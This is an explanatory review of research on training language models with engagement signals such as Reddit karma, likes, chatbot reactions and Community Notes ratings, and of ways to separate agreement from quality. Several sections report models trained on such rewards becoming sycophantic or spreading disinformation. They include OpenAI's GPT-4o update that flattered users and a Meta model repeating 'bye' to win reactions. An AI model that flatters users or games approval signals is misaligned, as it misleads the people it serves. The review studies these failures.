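A similar loop can form when people choose among a model's outputs and their choices become training data. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each prompt, and the dataset JourneyDB contains images that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains only on the outputs people chose. If people choose from a very large number of outputs each time, t rounds of retraining have the same result as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore correspond to β = 0.1,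 which is why the ranking example also ends at 47 to 1.

With further rounds of training, the outputs become less varied and concentrate on whatever people choose most. Adding original data in every round limits how far the model can drift. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when models learn from each other's outputs, human choices can have a stronger effect, a weaker one or the opposite of what people wanted.

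### When the bias doesn't grow

In the two-group example, x wins only if group A makes up more than about 57% of the voters. If the two groups vote in equal numbers, x wins 45% of individual choices, and the reward model correctly ranks y higher. y leads by only 0.21 instead of 0.5 because strong opinions on both sides obscure some of the difference in quality. Larger vote totals and stronger optimisation then favour the better text. This requires balancing the groups by votes cast rather than by membership.

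The bias can also cancel out across forums if nothing in the text or the prompt shows which side the voters are on. Suppose half of the pairs come from the forum in the example and half from one where group B has the 70% majority. A reward model trained on individual choices again puts y ahead by 0.21. If the labels instead come from the totals of 101 voters, x wins nearly every pair in the first forum and y wins every pair in the second, so y's lead falls to about 0.05. Neither side gains an advantage, but the labels lose most of their information about quality.

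Weak optimisation limits how much the bias grows, even when the reward favours the wrong text. If the model starts with even odds and the rewards are fitted to individual choices, the probability of x never exceeds its 59.5% share of the votes as long as β is at least 1. A very large β leaves the language model almost unchanged, so it learns little from either the voters' bias or their good judgements.

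## What happens to a language model trained on such a reward?

Training on engagement signals changes how language models write, and in several experiments it also made their answers less accurate or less helpful. The evidence comes from small models, simulated audiences and one company's chatbot. Nobody has yet shown how much of the decline in quality comes from people's preference for posts they agree with.

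### A reward based on karma

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, ran the most direct test, using votes on Reddit. They wanted to make language models better at "reading the room", or sensing when a conversation calls for humour, sympathy or restraint. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities, and counted a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to.

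This rule adjusts for the size of a community, since 50 points mean more in a small forum than in a huge one. But Scott and Roberts describe no correction for posting time, so early replies keep their advantage. A single vote can also decide the label when scores are low. For example, under a parent with 5 points, a reply with 2 points counts as rewarding and a reply with 1 point doesn't.

One of the training examples shows how easily readers' agreement can influence the reward. Someone asks why people are so incurious when they carry a whole library in their pockets. The rewarded reply argues that AI hasn't killed curiosity but has made distraction easier than learning. Readers may have upvoted it because it was well put, or because they already agreed with it. A model trained on such upvotes may therefore learn which opinions readers like, along with what they consider good writing.

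Scott and Roberts trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters to predict these labels from the conversation's text, without the subreddit's name, the author or the posting time. It classified 70.8% of new comments correctly. It would score a randomly chosen rewarding comment higher than a randomly chosen non-rewarding one about 75% of the time.

The researchers then used the reward model's scores to train six language models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. One version of each model was trained on ordinary chats and another on Reddit conversations. The versions trained on ordinary chats were given no Reddit posts at this stage, so the votes could affect them only through the reward.

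### Results for the six models

The table counts how many of the six models improved on each test.

| Test | After training on ordinary chats | After training on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 | 6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 5 | 1 |
| Avoiding toxic language | 5 | 3 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 5 | 2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0 | 3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0 | 0 |

The gains in humour recognition were consistent but tiny. The models scored between 0.489 and 0.512 before training, and the best score afterwards was 0.535. If the test contains equal numbers of jokes and serious texts, guessing would score about 0.5, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing.

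Toxicity depended on which conversations the models were trained on. Falcon 7B's toxicity score fell from 0.068 to 0.038 after training on ordinary chats but rose to 0.078 after training on Reddit conversations. Reddit training also made Falcon 1B and Llama 8B more toxic, but it made all three Pythia models less toxic. For the larger families, training on Reddit's language seems riskier than the karma reward itself.

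Training on a reward that favours agreement didn't consistently increase sycophancy. Falcon 1B's sycophancy score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 with ordinary chats and to 0.182 with Reddit. Llama 8B's rose slightly, from 0.998 to 1.011 with ordinary chats and to 1.103 with Reddit, and the Pythia models stayed close to zero. The overall reduction with ordinary chats wasn't statistically significant. The test covers only agreement with the user, whereas votes reward agreement with a forum's readers.

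The clearest harm was to truthfulness. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Model | Before training | Trained on ordinary chats | Trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
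| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less factual when they trained on ordinary chats. Scott and Roberts write in their abstract that factuality fell in every condition, but their results show all three Pythia models improving when they trained on Reddit. These improvements may not be real, because the two smaller Pythia models ended with almost identical scores (−5.435 and −5.436), although one is about 14 times the size of the other. That would be a strange coincidence if both had learned to answer more truthfully, and it may point to a fault in the training or scoring.

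Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, because the conflict appears even in models that practised on no Reddit text. This is plausible. Pennycook and Rand found that people were only slightly more willing to share true headlines than false ones, so a reward learned from popularity may do little to favour true statements. That isn't necessarily the case for every forum, since votes on Stack Exchange helped the largest WorldPM model choose correct answers.

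### Was karma the cause?

The experiment has no comparison reward, so the fall in truthfulness could come partly from the training method. Scott and Roberts could have measured how much truthfulness fell without karma by training the same six models in the same way with a reward based on paid annotators' choices or on randomly shuffled karma labels.

They did consider one such explanation, that the models forgot things during training. They reject it because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, with the largest drop from 0.653 to 0.623. That is reasonable evidence against forgetting in Falcon and Llama. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 0.25, and none of the Pythia models scored higher than that even before training, so the test can't show whether they forgot anything.

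The size of the fall in truthfulness is another reason for doubt. The reward was a probability, so the rewards for two replies could differ by at most 1, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight (β) of 0.5. Under the formula for the ideal solution, training could therefore multiply or divide a reply's probability by at most e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which changes its natural logarithm by at most 2. Scott and Roberts don't explain the scale of their truthfulness scores, but the scores look like log probabilities, and with ordinary chats five of the six fell by 8 to 14. If the scores are log probabilities, much of the change was a side effect on questions unlike the training chats, and another reward might have caused it too.

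All the models are small by current standards. Scott and Roberts advise caution about Llama 8B because the reward model is also from the Llama family, which may have made it easier for Llama 8B to exploit. They didn't test for political bias, which they list as future work.

### Adding the subreddit and the posting time

Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model that did receive the subreddit's name and the posting time. It predicted karma better, with accuracy and two related measures all rising by about 3–4%. They used it to train two of the language models:

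| Model and measure | Before training | Text-only reward | Reward with subreddit and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B: humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon 1B: toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B: sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B: humour | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia 1B: toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
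| Pythia 1B: sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

The reward that better predicted karma was clearly worse for training Falcon 1B, leaving it more toxic and more sycophantic than before training. The results for Pythia 1B are mixed, and the negative toxicity score is odd because toxicity scores normally run from 0 to 1. Both models did better on a test of stereotypes than before training, but they improved less than with the text-only reward.

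Scott and Roberts explain this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a convenient clue instead of the skill its developers care about. A reward model given the subreddit and the hour can predict many scores without evaluating the reply. But including the posting time should also help, because the model can attribute early comments' extra votes to timing, which makes it less likely to attribute them to wording.

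Another possible explanation is that the language models were trained on ordinary chats, which have no subreddit or posting time. The reward model would then have been scoring conversations unlike its training data. Scott and Roberts don't say what they used in place of the missing details. They tested only two small models, which is too few to settle the cause. Either way, a reward model's accuracy at predicting votes is a poor guide to its effect on the language model.

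### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a language model in place of voters. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social-media posts about news articles. For each article, the model being trained wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom read both posts and chose one. El and Zou kept the post that most characters preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

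Every character saw both posts, so exposure can't explain why one won. But as El and Zou describe the setup, the characters judged the posts without seeing the article, so they couldn't spot invented details, just as people who share a link without opening it can't.

After the second version of the training, the characters preferred Qwen's new posts to its original ones 57.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 52.4%. GPT-4o checked the models' writing for several kinds of problem, and the table shows how often it found them:

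| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

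El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This is the result for Qwen, which produced disinformation in about 49 of 1,024 posts after training, up from about 17. Some cases were minor. For example, the trained model wrote that 80 people had died in a bombing when the article reported at least 78 deaths. Llama's disinformation fell by 29%, although its posts also became more popular. The other problems became more common in both models, but some of the increases were very small, such as Qwen's increase of about four misleading sales pitches in 1,024.

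El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories. Populism and misrepresentation increased again for both models and both versions of the training. Disinformation on social media increased in one of the four cases and fell in the other three. What a model learns therefore depends heavily on the audience, even an imaginary one.

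El and Zou acknowledge that real readers know things the characters didn't, and that some would reject a post they recognised as false. They tested human readers only on sales pitches, where people chose the trained Llama's version over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This result shows that a preference learned from simulated buyers can carry over to people. It is little evidence about likes or shares, from which other people also learn something about the person who gives them.

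As with karma, a comparison is missing. El and Zou could have trained the same models on randomly chosen posts to show how much of the disinformation came from the training itself. Models may also associate engaging writing with divisive writing before any such training. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), researchers simply asked language models to make news articles more engaging, and the new versions were also more polarising.

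### Popular posts as training text

Developers can also use engagement to choose the text that a model imitates. The model then learns to predict the next word of popular posts, without a reward model.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all. They continued the training of four models on 1.22 million tokens of posts, and then briefly retrained each model to follow instructions. The results for Llama 3 8B, in points out of 100, were:

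| Share of junk in the training text | Science questions, answered step by step | Finding information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
| No Twitter posts | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Scores fell as the share of junk posts in the training data rose, but a 20% share made almost no difference. Training on the control posts also lowered scores somewhat, so part of the decline comes from training on tweets of any kind.

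Training on short posts could by itself explain why a model gets worse at handling long texts, so Xing and colleagues ran separate tests in which they selected posts only by length or only by popularity. Training on popular posts rather than posts with no engagement lowered the science score by 16.6 points, while training on short posts rather than long ones lowered it by 10.0. Length mattered more than popularity for finding information in long texts (16.9 points compared with 13.7) and much more for safety. Short posts added 28.6 points to a 100-point measure of how far the model went along with harmful requests, while popular posts added 6.4.

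Popularity therefore had an effect of its own, but the study compared extremes. The popular posts came from the top 3%, while nobody had reacted to the control posts, perhaps because they came from accounts with hardly any followers. The two groups probably differed in topic, format and type of author, and any of these differences could have affected the model. Xing and colleagues didn't measure whether readers agreed with the posts.

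The junk-trained model answered without any reasoning on 84% of the science questions it got wrong. This may be because popular tweets rarely work through a problem step by step, and the model imitates them. The damage was also hard to undo. After training on ten times as many instruction examples, the model still scored 17.3 points below its original level on the science questions.

### Reactions to a chatbot's replies

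Chatbot users can often react to a reply with a thumbs-up or a heart. These reactions are loosely engagement signals, but they differ from shares. Each reply is shown to the person who asked for it, so exposure hardly varies. Other people normally don't see the reaction, so users aren't following earlier votes or trying to impress followers. Agreement can still affect the signal, but it is the agreement of the person being answered, so flattery is a more obvious risk than it is with forum votes.

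In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem.

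OpenAI published no experiment that separates the thumbs reward from the other changes, so how much the reward contributed is unknown. The company's checks also failed. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well. Such a trial is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to seek approval, because it relies on users' approval.

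Meta's researchers have published a proper comparison. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "love" reaction, which only about one reply in 1,000 does. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on real users:

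| Weight of the "love" reward | "Love" reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1 reaction per 1,000 replies to 1.28. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop in helpfulness in the version that gained the most reactions.

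The word "bye" offers a rare example of a small bias growing during training. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the hearts partly reflected timing, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The most heavily trained model used the word about four times as often as the baseline and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both models trained with the "love" reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The theory of amplification predicts this kind of growth, which has nothing to do with agreement.

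The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users seldom love a reply that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Has anyone measured political agreement in such a reward model?

No published study appears to have directly measured whether a reward model trained on votes or shares favours the political opinions of the people who voted or shared. The closest work compares Reddit communities.

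In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, 63 of them political. They used the timestamp rule and required the winning comment to have at least twice the losing comment's score. They then trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name. The name would not improve accuracy if every community voted the same way. Including it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% in political forums and from 63.3% to 64.5% in forums on gender and sexuality, but only from 66.1% to 66.2% in science forums.

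The name helped more where communities disagree about values, which fits the idea that values affect votes. But it also helped by 1.1 points in history forums, where only some communities demand cited sources. A reward model can therefore use the name to infer rules and style as well as opinions. Agreement could also have a large effect even where the gain is small, because a question's wording may already reveal which community it comes from. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name is redundant in some forums. *ValueScope* (2024) describes a separate vote predictor for each subreddit, including political ones, but the preferences it reports are for formality and supportiveness.

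Other researchers have measured political leanings in reward models trained on more general preference data. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, though they scored the right-leaning ones higher on taxation.

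The same test would be easy to run on a vote-trained reward model, but the result would be hard to interpret. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, using facts from sources such as science questions and Wikipedia, with political content removed. These models leaned left in 11 of 12 cases, and the researchers couldn't find the reason. A reward model trained on Reddit votes could therefore lean left even if the voters' politics had no influence on it.

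Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven public reward models questions from American opinion surveys, turned each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and measured how close these came to the answers of 60 groups of people. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. This differs from what Fulay and colleagues' results would suggest, even though the two studies tested some of the same models.

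The difference may come from the methods. Fulay and colleagues recorded which of two opposing statements got the higher score, while Elle compared whole distributions of answers. A reward model with weak preferences spreads its percentages widely across the answers, so it will look closest to whichever group is most divided, even if it slightly favours another group's opinions.

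## Can agreement be separated from quality in the labels?

Agreement can be partly separated from quality, but only with data that public vote counts leave out. Researchers can weight votes by exposure, model the people who vote, ask people what they value, or edit the reward after fitting it. Modelling the voters comes closest to removing agreement, but the remaining signal is approval by people who usually disagree with each other, which isn't the same as accuracy.

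### Weighting votes by exposure

Joachims and colleagues used this correction for clicks on search results. It gives a vote more weight when the voter was unlikely to see the post. If p is the probability that a user saw it, that user's upvote counts as 1/p:

corrected votes = sum of 1/p over everyone who upvoted

In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 members, reply A reaches 80% of them and gets 80 upvotes, while reply B reaches 20% and gets 30. Dividing each reply's upvotes by the probability that a member sees it gives corrected counts of 80/0.8 = 100 for A and 30/0.2 = 150 for B, so B gets the label "better". If the probabilities are right, the corrected count is on average the number of upvotes a reply would get if every member saw it.

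If every user has the same probability p of seeing a reply, this is the same as dividing votes by views. The results can differ when p varies between users. Suppose a platform shows a post to 90% of the 5,000 users who agree with it and 10% of the 5,000 who don't, and that 2% of the first group and 1% of the second upvote it when they see it. The post gets 90 + 5 upvotes from 5,000 views, a rate of 1.9%. Dividing each vote by the voter's chance of seeing the post gives 100 + 50 upvotes from 10,000 users, or 1.5%. This weighting removes the advantage the post got from being shown mostly to users who agree with it.

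Exposure weighting estimates the votes each reply would get if everyone saw it, but it can't remove the effect of agreement on those votes. If most members share an opinion and tend to upvote what they agree with, a reply on their side will still get more upvotes than an equally good one on the other side. The better the weighting works, the more closely the labels reflect the majority's opinion.

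Weighting each vote by the inverse of the user's chance of seeing the post requires a log of what each user saw, which platforms rarely share. The estimates are also unstable when that chance is small, since one vote from a user with a 0.1% chance of exposure counts as 1,000. Capping the weights helps but brings back some of the bias. If a post's opponents never see it, weighting can't recover their missing votes.

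The timestamp rule is a rough substitute for view data when none is available. X publishes view counts, and its Community Notes team uses them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that divides a post's likes, replies and reposts by its views. But the model uses these rates to predict which posts need a correction, not to label one text as better than another.

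### Modelling the people who vote

Community Notes lets users of X attach short corrections to misleading posts. Contributors rate each other's notes as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the system's original name), predict each rating from four parts:

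predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + rater factor × note factor

"Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater term is one person's leniency. The factors place raters and notes on a line. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and raises the prediction. The model estimates these positions from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, and people who judge the same notes alike end up close together. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for viewpoint, and it determines whether the note appears.

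The model chooses the values that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared terms, including μ) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

Because the penalty on terms is five times the penalty on factors, the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before it credits the note itself. To see the effect, fix μ at 0.5, set every rater term to zero and place each rater at either +1 or −1. For a single note, the best fit is then:

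| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters at +1, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 18 at +1 "helpful", 2 at −1 "not helpful" | 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 at +1 "helpful", 10 at −1 evenly split | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 at +1 and 10 at −1, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

One side loves the note in the second row, and the model attributes all of that support to the note's factor. A simple count would rank this note above the third, which has 15 "helpful" ratings to its 18, but ranking by note term reverses the order. In the 2022 system, a note needed a term of at least 0.40 to appear, so only the last note would appear. If each side had ten raters and everyone on one side approved, about 81% of the other side would also have to approve for a note to reach that threshold.

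Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing notes to Twitter users in surveys. In December 2021, notes chosen by the model made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen simply because at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful". The team used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so chance may have inflated the 41% figure. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, but this survey did not test the 84% rule.

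Perceived helpfulness was higher for the notes the model selected than for those chosen by the simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans. However, nearly 80% of Democrats found the model's selected notes helpful in the later survey, compared with close to half of Republicans.

### True but divisive claims

The formula has no term for whether a note is true. Suppose an accurate note corrects a false claim about an election, and every rater on one side finds it helpful but only 20% on the other side do. With ten raters on each side, its note term is about 0.10, and the note stays hidden. An inaccurate note that both sides find plausible could score 0.50.

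Notes that appear seem to be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appeared.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, studied how the model handles disagreement that isn't between left and right. They refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings and gave each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The first line matched left-right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding this second line improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added little.

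Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. We would expect this if the system holds back notes that people reject because they distrust the sources. It isn't proof, because some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, as they acknowledge.

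Adding a second dimension wouldn't by itself get those notes shown, because their note terms were equally low in both versions of the model. The second dimension records that raters at one end supported the notes, which the one-dimensional version represents as weak support overall. Someone would still have to decide whether such a note deserves to appear. Wojcik and colleagues had expected to add dimensions as the data grew, but X's system still represented each viewpoint with a single number in 2026.

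In training data, a low note term doesn't have to mean "worse", which partly answers the objection. The 2022 system gave notes between −0.08 and 0.40 the status "needs more ratings". A developer could likewise discard pairs in which either text has a large factor, instead of labelling the divisive text as the loser. But the remaining pairs would teach a reward model little about contested questions, where agreement distorts votes the most.

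The model doesn't correct for exposure either. X publishes 7.76% of notes written in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the lower rate came from a shortage of raters rather than a shortage of notes that both sides could accept.

### Training writers on the ratings

If the note term is a better label than a vote total, it could also serve as a reward. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of people would rate a draft note, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected note term. A language model would then be trained to raise that term. Some of the team worked on Community Notes at X.

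They also warn that if rated helpfulness diverges from accuracy, training could produce notes that are persuasive, apparently neutral and wrong, with sources that raters have no time to check. It could also push every note toward the same bland, inoffensive style. In both cases, as described earlier, optimisation would amplify the reward's error, here a preference for notes that nobody objects to.

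X has since adopted a version of the idea. In June 2026, its own AI system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display, according to Miller and colleagues. One of the system's two writing models is a version of Grok, the company's language model, further trained on Community Notes data. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the best.

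These figures show that notes from such a system can win approval across viewpoints. They don't isolate the effect of using the ratings as training data, because the system also searches for sources, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Approval also isn't a check on accuracy, especially when the system was tuned to obtain it.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports another field test, with less favourable results: 13.07% of notes by language models reached "helpful" status, against 18.02% of notes by people. A smaller share of the AI notes ended up as "not helpful" (1.12% against 4.13%). But the AI notes went up later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring penalises notes with few ratings. Some of the gap is therefore exposure bias, which remains in a system designed to deal with agreement.

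X also lets contributors say what is wrong with a draft note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature in which a language model writes the note, and people rate it and suggest revisions in their own words. A comment such as "the statistic is out of date" distinguishes an error from a disagreement far better than a low rating does.

### Why vote totals aren't enough

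The Community Notes model learns viewpoints from who rated what, but a public Reddit score doesn't show who voted. If two replies have 40 upvotes each, one may have all 40 from the same camp and the other 20 from each of two camps. The model would give these replies very different scores if it had the individual votes, but vote totals can't distinguish them, no matter how many totals are collected.

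Some individual votes on Reddit are public because users could choose to reveal their voting history. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,966,122 of these votes, on 518,798 posts in 18 forums. It describes a system that lets a community choose certain members as curators and predicts which posts they would upvote. In a test with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, the system predicted a person's vote correctly 81.96% of the time. Predicting the majority's vote for everyone was right only 65.96% of the time, so knowing who is voting helps considerably.

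He and colleagues also mixed posts from six political forums and predicted how different groups would vote on them.

| Groups compared | Correlation of predicted upvote rates |
|---|---|
| r/Conservative and r/Republican | 0.84 |
| r/Conservative and r/Liberal | −0.34 |
| Random users and r/Liberal | 0.88 |
| Random users and r/Conservative | 0.00 |

The last two rows suggest that an ordinary vote total on these posts would closely match the preferences of r/Liberal and be unrelated to those of r/Conservative. The contrast partly results from the study design, since the researchers chose people who consistently upvoted posts in each forum and then tested them on posts from the same forums. The votes are also predicted, not real.

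A developer with access to the individual votes could fit the Community Notes formula to Reddit and see how often the post with more votes has the lower post term. That would give a first estimate of how many labels are reversed by agreement. A cruder option is to choose a panel with equal numbers from opposing camps and label a post as better only if both halves prefer it.

The data would limit either attempt. Posts average fewer than four votes each, while Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. Cura can fill some gaps with predictions, but its accuracy is only 62% for people with a single vote in the training data. People who publish their votes may also differ from those who don't. The votes are also on posts, whereas most preference pairs come from comments.

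Reddit could avoid most of these problems without exposing individual voters by publishing two vote totals per comment, one from each of two broad camps. That would be enough for a simple version of the method. Somebody would have to define the camps, and the choice would matter because camps based on left and right, for example, would miss a dispute about trust in institutions.

### Asking people what they value

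Another approach replaces votes with people's stated priorities. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and users give each value a weight between −1 and 1:

post's score = sum of (user's weight × post's score on that value)

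If a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. The method needs the text and images of the posts and a few minutes of the user's time, but no votes. The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed on X, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one by the platform. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight, and 61.5% of the time if they had changed more than one. Guessing would give 50%, so a feed built from several values looked only moderately different to the person who had designed it.

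The order of the posts changed a great deal, however. For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between X's ranking and the one based on their stated values averaged 0.06. Ignoring ties, that means the two rankings put only about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, so preference labels taken from them would match little more often than by chance.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see. The low τ can't show this by itself, since a random shuffle would also give a figure near zero. X had also already selected all of the posts, so the sample leaves out any it had filtered out earlier based on engagement. Better evidence is that people could recognise their feeds, and that the weights they chose tended to match their answers to a separate questionnaire about their values (average correlation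 0.39).

That second result also makes such scores problematic as labels. A post ranks highly because it expresses what the reader already cares about, so the score is close to being another measure of cognitive congruence. The researchers warn that people may see only posts that reinforce their views. Ranking by stated preference had a similar effect in Milli and colleagues' experiment.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person can raise or lower a value compared with the rest of the population. They also suggest adding posts that go against a reader's values but still have broad appeal, an approach similar to that of Community Notes.

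Value scores may be more useful for measuring agreement than for replacing votes. If voters filled in the questionnaire, researchers could estimate how much more often people upvote posts that match their values, and then compare posts at the same level of match. This would resemble the Community Notes model, but it would use viewpoints people reported rather than ones inferred from their votes.

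### Editing the reward

A developer who has only biased labels can still try to stop the reward model from passing the bias on. The difficulty is that an ordinary reward model's score doesn't show which features of the text earned it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead build the score from named parts:

reward = sum of (weight × score on one item of a rubric)

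One method uses 89 items from a 329-item rubric based on the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. A language model grades each answer on every item. The method then fits a weight for each item so that the total reward predicts which answers a judge prefers. Because each weight has a name, a developer can read it and change it.

This might work for votes as follows. Suppose forum votes are best fitted by a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.8 on agreeing with the forum's majority. A reply with an accuracy of 2 that takes the majority's side scores 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, while a reply with an accuracy of 3 that takes the other side scores only 1.5. Setting the agreement weight to zero changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.5, so the more accurate reply ranks higher. The agreement item still has to be included during fitting, because otherwise other items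 that correlate with the majority's opinion would absorb some of its weight.

Gaebler and colleagues tried to separate sycophancy from quality in preference labels. To score sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from a prompt, generated a new answer and checked whether the substance had changed. Three language models supplied the preferences by ranking answers according to Anthropic's document, which discourages sycophancy. When the researchers fitted a weight for sycophancy to each model's choices, it was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, but positive for Gemma. The rubric thus exposed a bias in Gemma's labels, contrary to the instructions, before any training took place.

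The researchers then added a penalty, used the new reward to pick the best of several prepared answers to each prompt, and trained the models on those answers. They then asked each model to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. The difference between the ratings shrank in all three models, including on a type of text left out of the training, but some remained even under the strongest penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to grading errors, since a sycophantic answer can be chosen if the grader misses the sycophancy.

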